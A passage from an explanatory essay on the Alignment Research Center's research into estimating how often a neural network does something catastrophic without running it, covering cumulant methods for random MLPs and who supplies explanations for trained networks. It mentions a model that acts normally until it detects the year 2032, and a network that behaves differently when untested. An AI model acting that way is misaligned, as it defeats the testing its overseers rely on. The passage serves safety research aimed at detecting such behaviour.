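The conjecture allows some surprises to have no reason. In a comment, ARC's Jacob Hilton considered possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each happen 1% of the time. There are about a thousand of them, so around ten should happen by chance. The principle concerns coincidences that happen much more often than this kind of counting predicts.

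Neyman expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. ARC would still like to know if the conjecture is false, since a refutation might lead the group to give up its belief that neural networks can be explained in this sense. The possibility of refutation is an advantage over Gowers's principle, which no mathematical result could refute.

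### Estimating a network's output without running it

ARC wants such estimates to find out how often a network would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count how often this happens, but that gives little information about events too rare to appear in the sample. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tried several methods on transformers with one to four layers.

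Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what knowledge of a network's structure could add. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, that each holds on one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability is then 10<sup>−18</sup>. You would need around 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see one case, but about three million are enough to estimate how often each condition holds. This estimate depends heavily on the presumption of independence. If the three conditions always held on the same inputs, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

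ARC distinguishes such reasoning from sampling. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, an initial argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. ARC's estimator would give 100 divided by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0001, because no structural argument shows that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. If the network does return 1 everywhere, someone has to give the estimator an argument that explains why. This approach makes sense for a network that may behave differently when nobody is testing it, although it looks perverse for an ordinary function.

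The newest result is about multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than language models. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights and applies a simple function to every entry. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate a particular network's average output, given its weights, over random inputs that follow a bell curve.

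The algorithm calculates how the numbers in each layer are distributed, instead of choosing inputs. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first are the averages, the next measure how pairs of numbers vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm works out each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and ignores any above a chosen order. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

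For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only n/ε², so its advantage grows with n. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, random weights and polynomial functions between the layers, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². Their experiments used networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and a common non-polynomial function. Their algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was even greater for rare events.

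This method has stronger support than the twin-prime estimate because a theorem limits its average error, so large errors must be rare among wide random networks. But the weights of a useful network aren't random. Training selects them because they make the network behave unusually, and any decision procedure the network has comes from that selection. For trained agents, the result shows little more than that beating sampling is possible in principle.

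Progress on trained networks has been limited. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete work on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Ignoring the higher cumulants may fail for these networks, because training can make those cumulants the largest. In the later overview, ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate.

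### Who supplies the explanation?

For a trained network, the estimator would need an explanation of the structure that training has added. That explanation could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. It might also simply state the answer. ARC's solution is to give the network an additional random input and require good estimates for most values of that input. A short explanation can't list all those answers, so it has to contain something more general.

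The explanation might also be false or selective, like the list of arguments that mentions division by 3 but not by 2. *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the estimator to check it. A second program would watch the training and write the explanation as the network develops, and the two programs together would have to give accurate estimates on average over many training runs. ARC defends leaving the explanation unchecked with the example of a training process that tries many random settings and keeps an extremely unlucky one. A program that watched the search can report what happened but has no short way to prove it. If the estimator had to verify such reports, its running time would be multiplied by roughly the number of weights, which ARC considers impractical.

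Watching the training might also help when the finished network can't be understood. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program's inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had followed the training might still know what went into it.

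Under this reply, trust rests on the process that produces the arguments rather than on the individual arguments. This meets the objection about selective arguments if nothing in the process creates an incentive to select them and the process has a good record on similar networks. But the guarantee is an average over training runs, and the people deciding whether to use a network have only one run, which puts them in much the same position as the agent on day 23.
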